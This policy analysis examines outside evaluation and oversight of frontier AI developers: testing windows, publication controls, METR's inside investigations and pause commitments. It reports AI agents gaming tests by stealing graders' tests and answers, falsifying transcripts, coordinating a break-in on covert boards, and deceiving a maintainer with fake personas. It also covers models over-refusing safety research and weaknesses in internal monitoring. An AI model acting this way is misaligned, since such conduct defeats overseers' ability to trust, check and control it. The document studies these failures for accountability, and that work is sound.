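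Compliance failures can be serious in themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works as intended. If a developer had promised in its framework to monitor agents' reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a compliance auditor could have found the gap by checking which systems were switched on, without settling any question about the nature of AI risk.

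The danger is that lawmakers will stop there. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that SB 315 was a positive development but a low baseline. He questioned whether such laws will lead to stronger ones or let modest standards "get locked in as the long-term norm". Companies that have invested in passing one kind of audit will have a reason to resist a different kind.

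Anthropic has proposed something in between. In a policy framework published alongside Amodei's June essay and quoted in the California committee's analysis, it suggested that an independent evaluator should review each developer's risk report. The evaluator would comment publicly on the quality of the analysis, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the risks. Anthropic also suggested that evaluators should generally face no restrictions on what they publish, except to protect confidential information. Its own lowest tier of evaluators need its approval to publish, so the law it recommends would give them more freedom than they have now.

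An evaluator working this way could explain why a threshold was too high or a test too easy without having to certify that a model is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Illinois could get much of the benefit by requiring audit reports to include that opinion. The state's emergency management agency has to send lawmakers any recommended updates to the Act by 1 January 2029, quite possibly before it has received any audit reports.

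## The record of testing before release

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules until August 2026. In the meantime, outsiders have mostly examined frontier models shortly before launch, when developers give evaluators temporary access.

Access to models before release was unusual for dedicated outside evaluators in 2024. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but it does not seem to have had special access to any model in the months that followed. Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) minimal access to a model. Companies did invite experts to red-team their models, but a specialist such as a bioengineer typically spent about ten hours trying to draw out dangerous answers, while a dedicated evaluator could bring tests that had taken something like 10,000 hours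 to build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving several evaluators access to unreleased models, including METR, Apollo Research, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some evaluators also got versions that are never released. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), teams working on cybersecurity and biology tested models both with and without safeguards. Other teams could read the chain of thought. But by default, OpenAI supplies the version it intends to release, and it offers more access only when a test requires it.

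### How long evaluators get

The Claude entries below come mainly from Anthropic's system cards. The figures for Google, and for OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled this list of quotations from company and evaluator documents and a person spot-checked it, so these figures are less reliable.

| Model and date | Evaluator | Time | What the evaluator tested | Publication |
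|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" | A checkpoint with black-box access; testers could switch off safety filters | Not clear |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's approval (general rule) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before launch | Pre-release checkpoint | METR published after OpenAI's review |
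| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | At most 7 days | An early snapshot | Summary in Anthropic's system card; terms not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | An early snapshot | Summary in the system card; terms not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of testing | An earlier snapshot that did not refuse requests | Brief description in the system card; terms not given |
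| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | An early snapshot | Summary in the system card; terms not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Not given; the first checkpoint arrived 12 days before launch | Two checkpoints | Summary written with Anthropic; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI's approval (general rule) |
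| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI's approval |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | A pre-release model | Not clear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before launch | Nothing | Nothing to publish |

Under the EU's code of practice, a testing window of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly 20 business days before launch, though it is unclear whether it kept access until launch. All the other windows in the table that began in 2025 or 2026 and have a stated length were much shorter.

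These figures are also less precise than they look. OpenAI said METR had 15 days to test its o3 and o4-mini models, while METR said it had three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI was counting working days. An evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may have fewer than seven days to test it, because setting up the software and writing up the results take time.

The table omits some testing, so a model with no entry for outside testing may still have had a good deal of it. Many developers disclose that outsiders tested a model but not for how long. Since February 2024, Anthropic has had a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the agency gives the company only high-level findings.

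Grades that cover external testing do little to fill this gap. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. OpenAI led the category, partly because it works with a varied group of outside testers. But the grade combines three measures of external testing with three of internal testing, and each expert decided how to weight them, so a company with strong internal tests could do well despite giving outsiders weak access. The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and cannot verify their claims.

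### What METR could and could not conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually informative because METR published the conditions it worked under as well as its results. OpenAI let METR query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to its agent software, answers to a risk questionnaire, scores on other benchmarks and information about internal incidents.

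METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, but Sol cheated too often for this to work. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had for any public model tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

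The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of METR's most informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

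METR nevertheless judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the level OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but it meant that the outside check on OpenAI's model depended partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

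METR focused on what Sol could do and learned less about whether it was aligned. METR knew from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI disclosed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these problems, since a company that notices small deceptions is more likely to notice large ones. But nothing on METR's list of what it received would have let it check whether OpenAI had disclosed every serious incident.

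METR might worry more about a successor model that behaved better, because the improvement could mean that the model had learned to evade monitoring. METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. The later embedded assessments were supposed to provide that access.

### Who approves the results

METR worked on Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. According to METR, the informal understanding was that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not try to change METR's conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as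 "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing includes excerpts from its contracts. Under one excerpt, evaluators must submit any publication for written approval, and confidential information includes the outputs of non-public models and any work an evaluator creates by using them. "Non-public models" covers individual versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. An evaluator who tested an early checkpoint, or a version without safeguards, could still need OpenAI's permission to publish those results after the launch, because the public never got that version. OpenAI therefore has the tightest control over results from the versions most useful for finding dangerous abilities. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people will still be interested in the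 model by then.

OpenAI says its reviews ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that were published after such reviews. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. METR called the Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and thought it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive details. These are good signs about how OpenAI has used its power, but they come from reports it approved, and outsiders would find it hard to learn of a report it had blocked.

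### What short notice and limited use do to a result

In 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff needed to check and report the results. Standard testing, which added manual work and some expert red-teaming, took another one to two weeks. The most thorough assessments could take several weeks. The institute would move to the next tier after a worrying result.

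An evaluator with three working days can complete the automated tests but has little time to investigate alarming results before launch. AISI has probably become faster since 2024. Anthropic published AISI's finding that Opus 4.6 did not sabotage research in any of the institute's tasks. AISI added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other ways the model could cause harm. It also noted that a model might wait to act until it was confident it would not be caught.

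Apollo ran into the same problem with the same model. Its preliminary tests found no extreme misbehaviour, but Opus 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and stated that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that statement, but the inconclusive result did not delay the release of Opus 4.6, which came twelve days after Apollo first received a checkpoint.

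Usage limits can shorten a test further. Evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its cap (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). If a connection allowed 40 attempts an hour, an evaluator with sole use of it could make 2,880 attempts in three days of continuous testing. If the model did something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, that evaluator would have a 94% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Four evaluators sharing the connection equally would each get 720 attempts and only about a 51% chance. If all four reported no problem, their reports would look like independent confirmation, although each evaluator had nearly an even chance of missing the behaviour.

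The high cost of new tests can also weaken an evaluation, even when the evaluator has generous access. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator who cannot afford that may have to use older tests that most frontier models now pass.

### Testing a version that never ships

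Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. This lets evaluators start earlier, but their findings apply to a version that is never released. AISI tested a snapshot of Opus 4.5, and the released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot and commented more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage, so it expected that AISI would have found none in the final version either. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* similarly reports no significant differences between versions on the dimensions that evaluators studied.

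In both cases, readers have only the developer's word that the outside results still apply. Opus 4.6 was handled better, because AISI itself later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Testing two checkpoints, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5, could also help, since an evaluator who sees behaviour change between versions has a reason to check a third. Any evaluator could rerun a small set of tests on the release version and report the differences if the developer finished the model early enough.

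### Why developers keep the windows short

A full 20 business days of testing is hard to fit into current release schedules. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the launch, put the gap between Anthropic's releases at a month or two, so a four-week test of every final version would take up half or all of that time. The commentary concluded that a few days were not enough. A company could reply that a modest update does not need a month of fresh testing, but that reply is weaker for a model the company presents as a big advance. Testing during training, which Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, prefers, would ease the conflict with launch dates.

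Outside testing can create risks. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, described cyber tests in which AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent offered harmful code to a real open-source project and used made-up personas to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. After such an incident, a developer could reasonably ask for stronger containment before sharing its next model.

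Developers also build on work from earlier models. AISI had noticed that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with AI safety research. No Anthropic employee had reported that this obstructed their work, but the company reproduced the problem and set out to fix it. With Opus 4.6, the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14% on Anthropic's own test and from about 60% to 26% on AISI's tasks. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6 and could build on earlier tests and results, which made those days more useful than three days with an unfamiliar model. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of an evaluation when the evaluator already knows the model family.

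A developer can sometimes save outsiders time by showing them its own experiments. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers for criticism. It changed some of the experiments in response, published which suggestions it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The reviewers could improve the experiments but still had to rely on OpenAI to run them.

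### Waiting for the next invitation

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to short testing windows and usage caps. It could also affect the findings in ways readers would have difficulty noticing, since an evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to soften a criticism or avoid an awkward test. But dependence does not always silence an evaluator. OpenAI approved a post in which METR warned readers that OpenAI had the right to block METR's conclusions.

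Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026, though it did give access to similar American organisations (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times). It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that AISI might not get further new models from either company.

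No public evidence suggests that Anthropic excluded AISI as punishment for publishing its findings about Mythos 5 only weeks earlier. Anthropic has not explained its decision, and it may have been more cautious about cyber tests after what happened in AISI's. American policy is another possible reason, because in June the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Anthropic's Fable 5. But as Ticong points out, AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations. OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, so at least one American developer was still giving the institute access at that point.

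Anthropic says it is working to widen access to Mythos 5.1. Until then, AISI could test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but Fable blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows. If AISI later found a fault in Mythos 5.1, approved customers would already be using the model.

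## Reports by evaluators who worked inside the companies

In late July 2026, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of agent misbehaviour and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what the agents did, how they reasoned, which safeguards were running, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

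METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and said a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

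On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on a narrower investigation, into the Hugging Face break-in. It is one of the few cases in which outsiders have worked inside an AI company and then published an account of what they found and how the company treated them.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research working under contract to METR, were to spend two days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They had seven questions to answer:

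- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI added the last question. The others resemble questions in METR's July proposal, but the agreement left out the harder half of it. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were also out of scope.

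OpenAI also set the period that the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. But OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigation therefore covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the start or end of the unauthorised behaviour it was part of.

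The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in a real attack, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in a similar situation.

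### How the investigators found out what was missing

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 additional transcripts and, late on the final day, all 1.2 million board entries. In their first draft, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how it had assembled the data or how much was missing.

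On 3 August, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they would need. OpenAI replied that collecting it all would take substantial extra time. METR agreed to go ahead with the data it had, provided it could describe the gaps. The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August. OpenAI then explained that it had chosen the transcripts by searching for terms related to steps of the break-in.

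The investigators used the message board to measure the gaps. An agent had written each message, so the message should appear in that agent's transcript if they had it. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and found the matching transcript for only three of those 15. With so few messages, the true share of attack messages they could match might have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even at the top of that range they were missing more than half of the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack, estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back a second time.

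For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board during the test. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought their total to about 1,300. The investigators then repeated the tracing test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts were missing small pieces.

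This check worked because the transcripts and the message board were separate records of the same events. With only the first 285 or so transcripts, the investigators could have suspected that something was missing but would have had no good way to estimate how much. An evaluator who receives only one archive from one company has the same problem.

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The extra transcripts let them match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so reconstruct joint projects involving hundreds of agents. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of those projects. On the last visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that was assigning much of the work.

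The investigators also learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this, but a new search found it in at least 96 transcripts. The cases were small and obvious tests, and they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

The investigation also changed the public account of the agents' motive. OpenAI had first reported that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR found that they seemed more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many were confident that their task was impossible, in which case stolen solutions would have been little use. A company that believed the first account might guard its answer keys better, but that would not stop agents from trying to trick the scorer.

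### An investigation carried out largely by AI

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI helped by switching off the cybersecurity filters that had obstructed this work and raising the investigators' usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

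Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran Sol. METR noticed no specific case in which its analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have caught one.

It did find ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The agent analysing the case did not make clear that this was plainly deceptive.

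The investigators checked what they could by hand, but individual messages were hard to understand without a lot of context. They ran twelve automated searches across the full set of transcripts and did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate manually, and that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. More time would have let people check more of the AI's work, so the short schedule made the findings less reliable even though OpenAI had supplied the data.

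### What OpenAI could remove from the report

METR and Redwood were free to describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used.

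Some of OpenAI's redactions prevent readers from fully checking the investigators' estimate of how much data was missing. The investigators first calculated that 7.5% of the agents' running time on the board was missing because their computing environments had reset. They judged this too high and settled on 3–4% of activity, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering it and part of the method. The lower number is probably sound, because the tracing test gave a consistent result.

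METR stated at the top of the report that, except where the text said so, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is useful because evaluators can change it to signal a serious redaction, even when they are not allowed to describe what was removed. Readers still depend on the evaluators' judgment of what is important.

Besides influencing redactions, OpenAI commented on drafts four times, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before both reports came out on 26 August.

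The investigators admit that worry about deterring future invitations affected their drafting and their decisions on redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and praise OpenAI for being forthcoming. The admission does not cast doubt on the numbers, but readers have reason to be more careful with the tone, because the investigators had an incentive to present OpenAI's conduct kindly, though that conduct was mostly out of scope.

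### Three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood also studied one of the subjects that the Hugging Face investigation excluded. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they wanted to estimate how much of the company's internal agent activity was monitored and to find out whether agents could disable or evade the monitoring.

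The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They still found several weaknesses despite these precautions.

Publication was far more restricted. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier work. The Hugging Face investigators, who worked at OpenAI in the same month, could mark many of the redactions in their report.

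METR and Redwood accepted these terms in advance. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, they said the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about OpenAI's monitoring. The need to keep security flaws secret does not explain why the evaluators could not say that OpenAI had removed something. The two nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

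OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses METR and Redwood found that affected its safeguards in production, but neither group has verified this. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. When the summary appeared, the system it described was three months out of date.

### Four companies in one report

METR had more editorial freedom in a project that covered four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI,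 and how fast its systems were improving.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which non-public facts METR could publish, so it could keep evidence out of the public report. METR also wrote the public report, and the companies had no right to approve it or rewrite its conclusions. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

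METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but lacked the means to make them highly resistant to security and monitoring measures. In a progress report to its supporters that June, METR (2026) wrote that the depth of its access had let it make this statement about risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR has reason to impress its supporters, but the claim is plausible, because an evaluator who has tested only the public models cannot say much about what a stronger internal model might do.

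METR said the arrangement was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its private report, readers would not know. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted these changes only when it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

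METR also said that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its work. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. Most careful authors would leave out such claims, whoever they concerned. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which is a bigger loss for readers because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want those comparisons.

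### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewing a risk report is more limited than either kind of investigation because the company chooses the argument. Anthropic explains why it thinks a particular risk is low, and METR reads the unredacted report and judges whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

Reviewers can still ask for more evidence. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and followed up on the arguments in the drafts. Anthropic provided further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review then went through several revisions. METR found Anthropic's redactions to the public version justified on balance.

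Repeated revision can improve a report while hiding how weak the first version was. METR later dealt with this problem by publishing reviews of successive versions. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained the differences between its two reviews in an appendix.

METR's most critical published review came in May 2026 and concerned automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and offered too few response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked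 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR therefore confirmed Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the company's case for it, which a simple pass or fail would not have shown.

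For that review, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The risk report relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results, so an ordinary reader would have struggled to notice the miscounted answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review, but recommended that readers consult the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it.

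Anthropic still has considerable control over whether and how these reviews take place. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. METR later reviewed two sections of that report.

### What access changed and what redaction changed

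The cases differ in how much the evaluators saw and how much control the company had over the result.

| Case | People and time | Evidence | Company's power over publication | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information, apart from the broad terms | How the behaviour arose in training; whether subtler falsification went unnoticed |
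| Monitoring exercise, OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some staff | Could redact sensitive information, and evaluators could not independently disclose this | Whether the fixes work |
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Team size not given; one-month assessment window | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Could withhold facts or leave silently, but not veto the text | How the companies compare |
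| Automated research review, Anthropic | Not given | The risk report, a draft internal review and written answers | No specific redactions for METR to comment on | Whether Anthropic's own evidence could have shown that the risk was low |

The findings changed when the companies supplied more than they first offered. Evaluators found the falsified transcripts and the full extent of the agents' joint projects only because OpenAI extended the original two days to six and provided a wider range of data. In October 2025, both sides revised what they had written after Anthropic supplied additional evidence.

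Redaction seems to have done less damage to the main conclusions. Readers of the Hugging Face report still learned that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it. METR could report that Anthropic's survey was weak without publishing the survey. In the monitoring exercise, readers lost nearly all the detail but still learned that OpenAI's system had weaknesses.

OpenAI's limits on data became visible because it later relaxed them, which let the investigators compare what they knew before and after. Nobody can make that comparison for a redaction that stayed in place and that the evaluators were not allowed to mention, or for the questions that OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that redaction is harmless.

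These cases are also few, and all of them involve METR. METR's *Featured Research* lists such work as partnerships and states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide free access to models. Taking no payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to invite it back. Most of what is known about how the companies behaved comes from evaluators who need such invitations.

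The companies also chose when to invite evaluators. OpenAI brought in METR when the incident was already public, after Hugging Face had discovered the break-in and contacted the FBI. A company has less reason to invite investigators when no one else knows about an incident. METR's proposed incident records might ease this problem. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, and readers would at least be able to see if one of the four was missing from the new report.

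## Who can stop or delay a model

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by the company's agents to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". A week later, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and within a week agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, set out this sequence in a September update. OpenAI employees made every decision to continue. METR and Redwood later reconstructed much of what the agents did, but even an outside evaluator on site that week could only have argued for a halt.

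### From being told to stopping a model

An intervention right can include any of five powers, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- to be told: the developer must inform the outsider of a plan, a result or an incident
- to recommend: the outsider may give advice, which the developer may ignore
- to require an answer: the developer must supply information or reasons
- to delay: the developer must wait for a fixed time or until it meets a condition
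- to stop or recall: the developer must end a model's training or use, or withdraw a model it has already released

Only a power to delay or stop a model takes the decision away from the developer. A company that faces a demand for such a power can offer something weaker and still truthfully claim that outsiders take part in its safety decisions. For example, if legislators want an agency that can block dangerous releases, the company might offer to brief the agency a month before a release. The briefing would be useful because officials could raise objections, but the company could still release the model on the planned date.

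Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. But outsiders who review Anthropic's own risk reports can only publish comments. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about development and deployment. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to respond, so their objections may arrive after Anthropic has acted.

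Anthropic says it will try to complete the outside review before the board's review. It also says it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, which is fair, because no company can create its own regulator. But it could promise on its own to wait for the reviewers' comments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied this promise to models that needed the strong protection against theft that Anthropic called the ASL-3 Security Standard. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed this protection before Anthropic could provide it, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic would also withdraw a released model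 if it could not reduce the risk in other ways.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's own protections are worse.

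These commitments do not cover a close race with a careless competitor. If Anthropic and OpenAI had equally capable models and a third company near the frontier took few precautions, neither commitment would require Anthropic to delay, because it would have no significant lead and not every competitor would be safe. If its rivals adopted the same clauses, Anthropic and its rivals could all continue development, even if they all considered their models dangerous.

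Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

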